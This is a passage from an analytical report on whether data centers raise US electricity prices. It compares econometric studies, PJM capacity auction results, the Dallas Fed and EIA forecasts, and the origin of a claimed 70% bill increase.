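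Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also used the geography of fiber-optic cables, but found that electricity prices rose in counties predicted to attract data centers, though only after some time. They based their predictions on where the terrain made long-distance cable routes cheap to build, where the network had historical access points, and the growth of large data centers outside the United States. They used foreign growth because it reflects worldwide demand for computing rather than conditions in any American county.

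Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found a very small effect. According to NCEA's brief, which Hiatt co-wrote, doubling a utility's data center capacity is associated with a 0.62% increase in household prices, or less than $1 a month. Unlike Meeks and colleagues, Ryu and Hiatt found the increase mainly at cooperatives and municipal utilities, and no significant effect at investor-owned ones. The brief describes these results as associations that may not be causal.

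Their wholesale results are larger. Across 55 pricing zones in Texas, the Midwest, the Plains and the PJM region, prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened. The increase came from the energy part of the price, which PJM and most other grid operators set at the same level across their whole grid, so the estimate may partly reflect differences between operators. *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed paper (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025. That would add nearly 3% to a bill if wholesale power made up 40% of it.

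| Study | What it compares | Change in data centers | Effect on household prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Capacity doubles | 2.4% decrease (3.5% as published) |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Data centers arrive | 2.1% increase |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties that share a utility with few others, 2010–2024 | A data center opens | 3.6% increase |
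| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties | More data centers | Increase after a delay |
| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Capacity doubles | 0.62% increase |

### Why the results disagree

The highway plan probably explains much of the gap. Each state's highway length in the 1947 plan is fixed, so Watten and colleagues couldn't use it to follow a state over time. Their main result compares states in the same region. If states with more planned highway already had cheaper electricity before the data centers came, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to data centers. This is a serious possibility because, in their data, states with lower prices attracted more data center capacity. Testing whether highway length also predicts household prices in 2000, when there were few large data centers, would help check for this problem.

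Highways could also affect electricity prices in other ways. They attract warehouses and factories, which spread fixed costs just as data centers do. The researchers allowed for each state's economic output, but a state with many factories uses far more electricity than one with the same output from offices. Larger states also tend to have more miles of highway, and a state's size affects the length of its power lines and the price of land for power plants.

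The important states of Texas, California, Florida and New York also contribute almost nothing to the main result, because each forms its own region and the method has no neighbors to compare it with. The method compares Virginia with the Carolinas.

Watten and colleagues defend the highway plan by arguing that a state's advantages changed during the decade. For example, some utilities became much slower than others at connecting new customers, and simply comparing each state with itself can't account for that. The objection is reasonable, but Alvarez and colleagues found an increase using a method that does vary over time. Their method also passed a relevant test, since it didn't systematically predict changes in counties before data centers began to expand.

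Without the highway plan, the estimates differ much less. The state data show roughly no effect, and Meeks and colleagues found a 2.1% increase for households.

State averages could hide an increase of that size. If data centers raised prices by 5.6% at a utility that sold a third of a state's electricity, the state's average price would rise by less than 2%. And if Virginia's data centers also raise prices in Maryland and West Virginia, comparing Virginia with those states understates its increase. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighboring states and found a slight increase that wasn't statistically significant, but highway length was such a poor predictor in this test that the result is very weak evidence.

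The findings may also differ because one set of researchers measured data centers' arrival and the other measured their capacity. A utility may have to build a substation and a line for its first data center before it sells that customer much power. Later data centers can use some of the same equipment. Prices could then rise when data centers first arrive and fall as they expand, in which case both sets of researchers would be partly right.

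The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, though. Watten and colleagues think the decreases take years to appear, but Alvarez and colleagues found that the increases come later. Counting arrivals also treats a 5-megawatt building the same as a 500-megawatt one, and measuring doublings treats growth from 10 megawatts to 20 the same as growth from one gigawatt to two. Settling the question would require applying both measures to the same utilities.

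The studies also conflict over which customers pay. Investor-owned utilities earn a return on what they build, which could explain why Meeks and colleagues found the largest price increases at those utilities. Cooperatives and municipal utilities often buy their power from others and have less protection against higher wholesale prices, which could explain Ryu and Hiatt's result. Both explanations are plausible, so neither study is a good basis for telling customers that their type of utility is safe from price increases.

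None of these methods is good at detecting an increase that affects the whole country. If data centers raise the national price of gas, customers in places without data centers pay more too, so the comparison cancels out the effect. Watten and colleagues expect this effect to have been small, because generating power for data centers used only about 2% of the gas consumed in the United States in 2024. They put the share of world consumption at 0.04%, but their own figures work out to about 0.4%, which is still small. However, they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has filled US export terminals to capacity. Because the US can't export more gas, domestic supply and demand have more influence on the domestic price.

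### Prices since 2024

Data that end in 2024 can't show how data centers affect prices once spare grid capacity runs out. Data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity that year, and companies had added no more than 6.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in any year since 2015. NCEA warns in its brief that price effects could be considerably larger in the coming years than those Ryu and Hiatt found, because most grids still had adequate reserves during the period they studied.

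Pennsylvania, which is in the PJM region, may be an early example of data centers raising electricity prices. The state's Independent Fiscal Office reports in *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) that the average supply rate utilities there charge households is 15% higher in 2026 than in 2025, mostly because wholesale energy costs more.

PECO, a utility with about 1.7 million customers in southern Pennsylvania, announced another increase for December. A household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $8.91 more, or 5.4%, because the supply rate will rise by about 11% and supply is around half of the bill. PECO charges customers exactly what it pays for power, so the increase is close to the full pass-through described earlier.

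*Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that PECO blamed demand that has outpaced supply, retiring power plants and higher capacity costs, but didn't mention data centers. PJM, the grid operator, told Edwards that high prices are due primarily to data centers arriving without enough new supply. This is PJM's judgment about its own market rather than a measurement, and nobody has yet separated the effect of data centers on these bills from the effects of gas prices and plant closures.

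*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models how the balance could change in Texas, where 371 announced projects would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. That is nearly twice the capacity that companies added in the whole country between 2015 and 2024. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with about 1.12 cents coming from higher wholesale prices and 0.52 cents from transmission charges. If companies can build gas plants near the data centers, the total increase falls to 0.92 cents.

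In this model, data centers pay part of the transmission network's cost, which saves households 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour. That offsets only about a fifth of what the higher wholesale price costs households. Their costs still rise by 1.64 cents, compared with 1.87 cents if data centers paid no share of the network.

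## Why did capacity prices jump in the grid that serves Virginia?

The price PJM pays power plants to be available rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day in its July 2024 auction and has been at least $325 in every main auction since. A plant earns this capacity price every day for each megawatt it can reliably provide, on top of what it earns for the electricity it generates. Forecasts of demand had grown, mostly because of data centers, after years in which more plants closed than opened.

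### From the forecast to the bill

PJM holds a main auction for each delivery year, which starts on 1 June. The auction begins with a forecast of peak demand. The forecast for 2027/28 was 164,579 megawatts, 5,250 more than for the year before, according to Langbein's *Review of 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Results* (2025), a PJM presentation. Calpine Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025) attributes 5,100 megawatts of that growth to data centers.

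PJM then adds a reserve, which was 20% for 2027/28, to keep power shortages to about one day in ten years. It also discounts each plant's capacity for the risk that the plant won't be available when the grid is under most strain. An average megawatt counted as 0.772 that year, so the target was

peak demand × (1 + reserve) × average discount = 164,579 × 1.20 × 0.772

or 152,400 megawatts by PJM's rounding. Some utilities secure capacity for their own customers outside the auction, so PJM subtracts their share.

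Plant owners offer their discounted megawatts at a price, and large customers can offer to cut their demand. PJM limits how much owners can ask for capacity from existing plants, because a few large owners could otherwise push the price up. The most expensive offer PJM needs sets the price for everyone, as in the energy market. If the offers run out before PJM reaches its target, the price rises to the most PJM will pay at that level of reserves, or to a cap.

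PJM collects the money from utilities and retail suppliers. Each one's share depends on how much its customers use in the grid's five highest hours of summer demand (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). A household responsible for 2 kilowatts in those hours would cost its supplier $1.76 a month at a capacity price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, and $20.27 at $333.44.

### How a small shortage multiplies the price

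Suppose plants offer 96 gigawatts for $10 or less, another 6 for $30, and the last 2 for $250. The price cap is $330.

| Capacity needed | Capacity bought | Price per megawatt-day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts | $30 | $3.0 million |
| 103 gigawatts | 103 gigawatts | $250 | $25.8 million |
| 105 gigawatts | 104 gigawatts | $330 | $34.3 million |

A 3% increase in demand multiplies the price by more than eight, and nearly all the extra money goes to plants that would have been available anyway. Closing 3 gigawatts of the cheapest plants would raise the price by the same amount.

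PJM's spare supply has nearly disappeared. In the auction for 2024/25, 8,530 megawatts of offered capacity went unsold, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). In the auction for the following year, 1,020 megawatts went unsold. In the latest auction, PJM bought all but 77 megawatts of the capacity that owners offered for the whole year.

### Five auctions

| Delivery year | Results | Price per megawatt-day | PJM's estimate without the temporary cap |
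|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | $28.92 | No temporary cap |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | No temporary cap |
| 2026/27 | 22 July 2025 | $329.17 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 17 December 2025 | $333.44 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | 14 July 2026 | $325.00 | $554.72 |

These are PJM's prices. The February 2023 date comes from PA Environment Daily's *PJM Interconnection Latest Power Auction Results In $164.70/MW-Day Clearing Price* (2026). PJM noted in its July 2025 announcement that the $269.92 price did not apply to the Baltimore and Dominion zones, where prices were higher. Consumer advocates from four states and Washington, D.C., put the highest at $466.35 in a complaint to federal regulators, Joint Consumer Advocates (2024).

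Customers start paying each price months or years after the auction that sets it, so the dates are easy to confuse. The auction behind the first jump ran from 17 to 23 July 2024, according to *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Customers began paying the $269.92 price in June 2025. The 2025 white paper dates the jump to December 2024, although the article it cites is from July of that year.

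### The cap and the emergency purchase

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. It originally covered two auctions, but PJM and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, have extended it to four. The cap comes with a minimum price, to give investors some certainty.

PJM estimates that its latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 more megawatts. PJM warns that owners might have made different offers without a cap, and that a cap can discourage investment. The effect on investment will matter more the longer the cap lasts. For now, a higher price could do little to bring new gas plants into service by 2028 because of the turbine backlog.

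The last two auctions left PJM short of its target, by 6,517 and then 6,831 megawatts. PJM (2026) reported that they were the first in which the whole region fell short. The region will have a reserve of 14.7% in 2028/29 instead of 20%, which makes blackouts more likely but not certain.

PJM wants to fill the gap with a one-time emergency purchase. FERC accepted most of the plan on 29 September 2026 but suspended it for five months. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives the new terms: bids in March 2027, contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of up to $555 per megawatt-day. That price is almost the same as the estimated price without the cap, but PJM would pay it only for the added capacity. Buying 6,831 megawatts at $555 would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

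The purchase may turn out much smaller. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have since lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the target could fall to 630 megawatts. If they are right, customers will pay the capped price in 2028/29 largely because of a shortage that was forecast but does not occur.

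The same doubt applies to the next auction, for 2029/30. Bidding is due to run 9 to 15 December 2026, with a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91. On 27 November, consumer advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone the auction and have PJM buy capacity for data centers separately. PJM had planned to leave new data centers out of the auction, but dropped the plan after FERC rejected a related proposal in October. PJM's board has refused to delay, partly because removing data centers from the forecast could weaken reliability, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). FERC had not ruled by 4 December.

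The advocates have a good argument about timing. Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM, points out that PJM's new review of large customers' forecasts will first apply to the forecast PJM finishes around February 2027. A December auction will therefore use figures that haven't gone through that review.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers?

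The market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four auctions to data centers. It makes such estimates by rerunning an auction with data centers removed from the demand forecast and comparing the cost with the actual result.

| Delivery year | Total cost | Cost attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
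| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

RTO Insider reported the monitor's figure for 2025/26, and Utility Dive reported those for 2028/29 and all four auctions. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion for the first three auctions together. Subtracting the figures for the other two auctions leaves $7.3 billion for 2026/27.

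The cap limits the total cost and therefore how much the monitor can attribute to data centers, so their falling share doesn't mean that they matter less. In the latest auction, the cost without data centers would have been $10.1 billion, which implies a price well below the cap. PJM estimates that the auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, and data centers would account for about two thirds of that.

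Data centers pay the same price for capacity as everyone else. At the 2029/30 cap of $337.83 per megawatt-day, a data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts would pay $12.3 million a year, by Liu's figures. But each extra dollar per megawatt-day adds about $50 million a year to the cost of all the capacity in the auction. If the data center raises the price by 25 cents, the added cost to other customers is about as much as the data center pays for its own capacity.

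Utility Dive reports that data centers that don't exist yet account for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost in the auction for 2027/28. Forecasts of data center demand are therefore more to blame than the electricity data centers use now. A small top-up auction for 2026/27, held in February 2026, cleared at $164.70, about half the price in the main auction. Capacity may have looked less scarce closer to the delivery year, but such auctions cover too little capacity to prove it.

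### Plant closures, auction rules and slow construction

According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor concluded in June 2025 that capacity market conditions were "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". That conclusion is too strong, because a price jump can have several causes, each of them necessary.

In the example above, suppose data center demand grows by 1.5 gigawatts and 1.5 gigawatts of cheap plants close. The price rises from $30 to $250, but it would have stayed at $30 if either change hadn't happened. An analyst who removes only one of the changes will therefore attribute the whole increase to that one. The monitor's method is useful for estimating how much customers would save if the data centers weren't in the forecast, but it doesn't divide responsibility among the causes.

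Plant closures contributed to the jump. Generating capacity inside the region fell by about 12,600 megawatts, or 6%, between the auctions for 2021/22 and 2025/26, according to PJM's figures. Owners had little reason to keep old plants open because capacity prices were $50 or less in the three years before the jump.

PJM's rules also contributed to the first jump. PJM sometimes pays a plant to stay open past its planned closing date because the local grid needs it, but the rules didn't require PJM to count that plant in the auction. Utility Dive reported that consumer advocates complained customers had to "pay twice for reliability", and that the market monitor supported their complaint. A group representing state regulators estimated that leaving out two such plants would add about $14.5 billion to the cost of the next auction, according to the same outlet. PJM has since entered such plants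 at a price of zero. It did this in the latest auction, but the price still hit the cap and supply still fell short, so the old rule can't explain current prices.

PJM also changed how it discounts capacity. On average, each megawatt of installed capacity in the auction counted as about 0.97 megawatts for 2024/25, but 0.79 for 2025/26 under the new method. Total offers fell from about 149,000 to 136,000 megawatts, even though Dominion's plants returned to the auction that year. The change didn't create a shortage of 13,000 megawatts, because the target uses the same discount and fell too. But it reduced the capacity credited to some plants much more than to others, which makes it hard to compare prices before and after.

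Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's planning model and, in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on how data centers get their power. Even if they are right, their $12 billion can't be subtracted from the monitor's $29.4 billion, because a lower reserve target and a lower data center forecast would each remove the same shortage.

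Construction has also been slow. The auction for 2026/27 attracted nearly 2,700 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400, according to PJM. The next two auctions added only 774 and 525 megawatts. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, attributes the delays to permitting, siting and equipment shortages. PJM has also been holding its auctions two years or less before delivery instead of the usual three, which leaves developers less time to respond to a high price.

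Greene and Willey (2026) argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that PJM's market has come to depend too much on short-term prices. Longer contracts would protect more customers from a jump like the one in 2024, but they wouldn't have produced more turbines.

### What customers have paid

Boswall and colleagues put the increase in power bills in the PJM region at about 20%. That figure covers the whole bill, so some of the increase comes from fuel and local power lines. Before the $269.92 capacity price took effect, Maryland's consumer advocate expected it to raise bills in the state by 2% to 24%, depending on location.

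Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from $43.5 billion in 2024, Utility Dive reports. The higher capacity price applied for seven months of 2025. Based on the auction totals, it would have added roughly $7 billion, or about a third of the increase. Higher energy prices probably caused most of the rest.

Customers of utilities that own plants have some protection, because their utility sells capacity at the high price as well as buying it. If a utility needs 10,000 megawatts and owns 8,000, a price increase from $28.92 to $325 per megawatt-day raises its net cost by $216 million a year. A supplier that needs the same amount but owns no plants pays $1.08 billion more a year. The utility's customers benefit only if regulators make it pass on what its plants earn. As with energy, their protection shrinks if data centers increase the utility's needs faster than it can build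 plants.

### Is this the increase that the 2026 study predicted?

PJM's shortage supports the study's explanation for Virginia's large increase. When demand grows faster than companies can build plants, a small shortfall in supply can raise prices across several states. The shortage may be worse than the model allows for, because the model probably sizes plants in advance for 2030 demand.

The study reports a different price, the locational marginal price, which is per megawatt-hour, while PJM charges for capacity by the megawatt-day. For a customer that uses power at a constant rate, a capacity price of $28.92 per megawatt-day works out to $1.21 per megawatt-hour, and $333.44 works out to $13.89. If energy costs $40 per megawatt-hour, then although the capacity price rises more than elevenfold, the price of energy and capacity together rises from $41.21 to $53.89, or 31%.

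The combined price of energy and capacity is the better comparison, because the study's model probably has no separate capacity payments and recovers the cost of plants through its hourly prices. The baseline should be a future without data centers, not an earlier year. The monitor's estimate for 2028/29 implies a capacity price of roughly $200 per megawatt-day without them. With energy at $40 per megawatt-hour, raising the capacity price from $200 to the capped $325 increases the combined price by about 11%, and raising it to the uncapped $555 increases the combined price by about 31%.

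Neither figure includes data centers' effect on the price of energy itself, which could be large. Both are averages for all of PJM rather than for Virginia. They make a steep increase in Virginia believable, but they can't confirm that it would be 57%.

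## Do other forecasts agree?

In the closest comparable forecast, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, data centers raise national wholesale electricity prices by 12.3% in 2028. That is within the 2026 study's range of 6% to 29% for 2030. Other forecasts are larger, including a 79% increase in Texas and a 70% increase in household bills, but they measure different things. None of them independently confirms the 57% for Virginia.

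### How the Dallas Fed model works

Kay and colleagues worked out what it costs to run nearly every large fossil-fuel plant in the lower 48 states. They then found the cheapest way to meet demand in each of 22 regions, hour by hour. A plant's running cost per megawatt-hour is

fuel needed × fuel price + operating and maintenance cost + pollution permits

In 2025 this averaged $31 for coal units, $47 for gas units and $356 for oil units. Wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants run first, and the last plant needed sets the price, as in the 2026 study. This set-up allows for maintenance and breakdowns, which the 2026 study's set-up probably does not.

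The bigger difference is that the Dallas Fed program is a dispatch model, which only calculates which of the available plants to run and can't add new ones. Its prices therefore cover running costs but not the cost of new plants.

To measure the effect of data centers, the researchers subtracted the data centers' electricity use from each region's demand and ran the model again. They took locations and opening dates from Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. About a third of the sites don't report how much power they can draw, and none report how much they actually use, so the researchers tried four scenarios:

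- In the high scenario, every data center runs at full power all the time, which the researchers consider highly unlikely.
- The two middle scenarios use average utilization rates reported by the industry. One spreads demand evenly over the day, and the other concentrates it in business hours.
- The low scenario has half the demand of the middle ones.

In the versions from March and April 2026, data centers had already raised national wholesale prices by 2% to 6%. The increase was largest in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas, at about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10%. The next largest was $4 in the Pacific Northwest. Texas had the second-largest concentration of data centers, but its price rose by less than $1, probably because companies there have built many new power plants.

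In one of the middle scenarios, data centers raised payments to fossil-fuel plants by $34.4 billion between 2021 and September 2025, but raised production costs by only $21.8 billion. The other $12.6 billion is extra revenue that plants earn when a more expensive plant sets the price. More than half of it came from regions without competitive markets, where regulated rates should eventually return the money to customers.

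The model reproduces ordinary prices fairly well. Its average price is 3% below the actual average when the highest-priced 1% and lowest-priced 1% of hours are excluded. With those hours included, it is 12% below, because the model misses most price spikes. Data centers raise prices most when the grid is strained, so missing these spikes probably makes the estimates of their effect somewhat low too.

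### The forecast for 2028

Kay and colleagues assumed that demand from customers other than data centers grows as EIA expected in 2021, before the AI boom, and that power plants open and close on the dates their owners have reported. In the middle scenarios, 60% of planned data center capacity connects to the grid, and the rest is either never built or generates its own power. In the low scenario, 30% connects.

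In the March and April versions, wholesale prices in 2028 were about 20% higher with moderate data center construction than with no data centers. They were about 50% higher if companies built everything and ran it at full power. In that case, demand exceeded the available supply in many hours.

The researchers justify their fixed list of plants by noting that a new plant can wait more than five years for a grid connection. They also tested what happens if a quarter of the planned plants would never have been built without data centers. The results barely change until late 2028, when the main estimate overstates the price effect by around 10%. Canceling the planned plant closures lowers 2028 prices significantly, but mostly in a few regions, such as the upper Midwest and upstate New York. Slower construction of wind and solar farms increases the effect of data centers.

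Kay and colleagues call Wade and colleagues' 2025 white paper the most closely related work, but criticize it for lacking detailed data on where and when data centers operate and for assuming fixed growth rates. The criticism about location is fair, since the white paper started from a national curve and divided it among regions. The criticism about growth is only partly right, because although the white paper chose its growth rate in advance, its curve flattens as demand approaches a ceiling. Using a list of sites also has a weakness, because developers announce projects they never build. Kay and colleagues apply a single 40% discount nationwide, but the share of projects never built could be very different in Virginia and Texas.

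### What changed in October

The October 2026 revision puts the national effect at 6.9% by 2025, slightly above the old range. For 2028, Kay and colleagues now give 12.3% in their preferred scenario, well below the earlier 20%. The main change in method is that 23 regional markets can now trade with each other, up to the limits of the transmission lines between them. In the earlier versions, the power flowing between regions stayed the same with or without data centers.

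Holding electricity flows between regions fixed can hide part of data centers' effect on prices. Suppose data centers in Virginia force coal plants to run in both Virginia and Ohio, and both states pay $42 per megawatt-hour. If a model removes the data centers but keeps Ohio's exports unchanged, the price falls to $30 in Virginia but stays at $42 in Ohio, so the estimated effect in Ohio is zero. If the model also allows Ohio's exports to fall, Ohio's coal plants shut down too and its price drops to $30. The estimated effect of the data centers is then a 40% increase in both states. The revised abstract does report that trade spreads the effects to regions with few data centers.

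In the forecast for 2028, trade probably lowers the estimate. A region that has to meet all its new demand alone soon needs its most expensive plants, and some regions run short of power. If the region can import, a neighbor's idle gas plant may be enough. This would explain how the same change could raise the 2025 estimate and lower the 2028 one, though the researchers may have changed other inputs too.

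The revision also raises the share of the extra payments that goes to lower-cost plants from 37% to roughly half. It reports a 15.0% increase in northern Virginia by 2025. The earlier figure of just over 10% was for Virginia and the Carolinas together, so the two figures may not cover the same area.

The new forecast is a smaller change than the drop from 20% suggests. In their March article for the Dallas Fed, *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor thought the most likely outcome was between the low and middle scenarios. In the low scenario, monthly price increases stayed below about 12%.

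### What it would mean for bills

In the March version of the paper, Kay and colleagues assumed, without estimating pass-through, that suppliers pass the full dollar increase on to customers within a year. They also assumed that energy costs make up about half of the retail price. Under these assumptions, a 20% wholesale increase would raise retail prices by 10%. The revised 12.3% wholesale increase would raise them by about 6%, or about 5% with the 40% wholesale share used in earlier examples.

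The effect on inflation is small because electricity accounts for only 1.27% of consumer spending. In the article's plausible scenarios, data centers add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual inflation in 2030. If every planned data center connected to the grid and ran at full power, they would add 1.02 points.

In April, the team dropped the inflation estimate and instead asked when new demand could lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Even if data centers need no new lines or equipment, this can happen only if

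fixed share of the bill ≥ (1 + d) ÷ (1 + d + η)

where *d* is the percentage by which data centers increase electricity use, and *η* is the percentage increase in supply that comes with a 1% increase in the wholesale price.

If data centers increase electricity use by 10% and the wholesale price by 12%, *η* is 0.83, and fixed costs have to make up at least 57% of a household's bill for the bill not to rise. A household that pays $150 a month, $90 for fixed costs and $60 for wholesale power, is just above that threshold. Its fixed costs fall by $8.18 and its wholesale costs rise by $7.20, so it saves about a dollar a month. If the wholesale price rose by 15% instead, the household would pay 82 cents more.

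Kay and colleagues found that the threshold is 56% in the median region and above 80% in many regions. If energy is half of the retail price, as they assumed in March, bills in the median region would rise even without spending on the grid.

That result is more pessimistic than Watten and colleagues' finding that data centers lowered household prices. The two are compatible because Watten and colleagues expect lasting demand to bring new plants that cost less than the existing ones, while Kay and colleagues hold the plants fixed. The threshold is also too high for regulated utilities that own their plants, because their customers pay the average cost of generation. But data centers charged only the wholesale price pay none of the fixed costs.

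### Better power lines or better locations

In the April version, the researchers also merged neighboring regions into larger markets with no limits on the power lines inside them. This greatly reduced the effect of data centers in Virginia and the Carolinas and lowered the national average price. Prices rose in some other regions because idle plants there started running to supply neighboring regions. The calculation doesn't include the cost of building the lines.

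Kay and colleagues then asked where data centers would do their computing if the only goal were to minimize the cost of running power plants. Texas would have handled about 49% of it in 2024 and 2025, rather than the actual 11.7%. The share for Virginia and the Carolinas would have fallen from 38.8% to less than 1%. This would have saved $50 million to $100 million in most months, or roughly 15% to 30% of what data centers added to production costs.

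These are upper limits because the calculation assumes computing can move anywhere in the country from hour to hour and ignores the limits on power lines between regions. It also leaves out the delay in sending data long distances, construction costs, and the spare computers companies would need in each place.

The 2026 study found that spreading data centers out reduces the regional spikes but hardly changes the national average. In Kay and colleagues' model, the cheapest arrangement is uneven, with more than three quarters of the computing in just four regions that have cheap spare power plants: Texas, the upper Midwest, the Southwest, and an area covering Kansas and western Missouri.

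### Why one forecast has Texas prices rising 79%

The largest wholesale price increase from a government forecaster is in EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (March 2026). It is a stress test rather than a prediction. It starts with EIA's February forecast, which already included rapid data center growth, and raises the demand growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with a lot of data center construction and by one percentage point elsewhere. In this scenario, no extra power plants open because nobody could build them in time, and gas costs power companies about 50 cents more per million British thermal units.

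According to Utility Dive, demand in Texas grows by 15% a year instead of 10%, so it is about 9% higher in 2027 than in the February forecast. That raises the wholesale price by $37 per megawatt-hour, from about $47 to $84. In the PJM region, demand grows by 4.7% a year instead of 3.2%, so it is 3% higher by 2027. The price there rises by only $2.60, or 4%. Prices in New England, New York, California and the Southwest also rise by 4% to 5%.

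Texas has about three times as much extra demand as PJM in percentage terms, but its price increase is about 20 times as large. Its grid has few connections to the rest of the country, so it can't import much power when it runs short. Prices there are highest in late summer, when demand peaks and the wind is usually weakest. PJM can import from its neighbors and has spare coal and gas capacity. The 4% increase covers only energy prices, though, and PJM's recent shortage has mainly raised capacity prices.

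EIA's high-demand case looks less likely now than it did in March. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause on new data center development in Texas, and EIA trimmed its forecast for the state, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). In September, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) cut expected 2027 electricity sales in the region that includes Texas by another 4.7%. EIA's November *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that gas will become 19% cheaper for power plants in 2027, while the high-demand case assumes it will become more expensive.

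A longer shortage could have a similar effect. *AI for AI* (2026) models Texas with data centers growing as fast as the grid operator projects, and finds that the average wholesale price roughly doubles within a decade if nobody adds power plants in response. This is a useful warning, but many kinds of power plant can be built in ten years.

### Where did "70% by 2029" come from?

In November 2024, the Jack Kemp Foundation, a think tank in Washington, D.C., said that AI data centers could raise electricity bills by up to 70% in five years. Its press release, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI data centers could drive up consumer electricity prices 70% by 2029* (2024), added that the average household could pay $1,200 more a year. A 70% increase in retail bills would be a much larger change than a 57% increase in wholesale prices, because wholesale power is only part of a bill. If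 it makes up 40% of a bill, the wholesale price would have to rise by 175% to raise the bill by 70%.

The 70% figure comes from an argument about supply, not a simulation of the power market like the ones above. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers could cause Virginia energy prices to rise 75 percent*, the report by Ike Brannon and Sam Wolf argues that regulators will have to allow rate increases of as much as 70% unless companies invest billions of dollars in new plants and lines. Brannon also argues in Fast Company Middle East's *AI data centers could make your electric bill go up by 70%* that without more supply, the only way to deal with the demand is to raise prices. The 70% is therefore the top of a range that applies if supply doesn't grow to meet demand.

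Accounts of the report differ on the size and timing of the increase. The press release gives five years, but Sweeney, in *AI and data centers could drive cost of energy up by 70%*, gives a range of 25% to 70% over ten years. Data Center Dynamics gives 25% to 75% by the end of the decade, for Virginia. The period matters because a 70% rise requires annual increases of 11% over five years but 5.5% over ten.

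The report's case study is northern Virginia, but the press release applies the result to the average American household. The $1,200 is almost exactly 70% of the $1,704 the average household paid in 2024. Brannon and Wolf acknowledge that rates are "difficult to forecast" and that it is unclear who will pay for the increases. The press release includes neither caveat.

Dominion Energy's spokesperson called the 70% figure "way off" and said the company expected household bills to grow by about 2.5% a year through 2039. That growth compounds to about 28% over ten years from all causes, slightly more than the low end of the foundation's range. Dominion has an interest in playing down future increases. The foundation's president may also have a conflict of interest because, according to Data Center Dynamics, he is an executive at a data storage company that could benefit from the report's findings.

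Prices since then make a 70% increase by 2029 very unlikely. The average household price was 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, so that increase would bring it to about 28 cents. In its November outlook, EIA expects 18.7 cents in 2027, and the price would then have to rise another 50% in two years to reach 28 cents by 2029.

### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecast | Price and year | Baseline | Demand assumed | New plants | Increase |
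|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 study | Wholesale, 2030 | No growth in data centers | Up to 20% of US electricity, including mining | Model can build them | 6%–29%; 57% in Virginia |
| Kay and colleagues, March and April | Wholesale, 2028 | No data centers | From moderate construction to every planned site at full power | Fixed list | About 20%–50% |
| Kay and colleagues, October | Wholesale, 2028 | No data centers | Preferred scenario | Not chosen by the model | 12.3% |
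| EIA high-demand case | Wholesale, 2027 | February forecast | Total demand grows 50% faster in Texas and PJM | Fixed list | 79% in Texas; 4% in PJM |
| *AI for AI* | Texas wholesale, within a decade | Starting price | Grid operator's projected growth | None in response | About 100% |
| Jack Kemp Foundation | Household bills, 2029 or 2034 | 2024 bills | Growth based on northern Virginia | Too little investment | Up to 70% |

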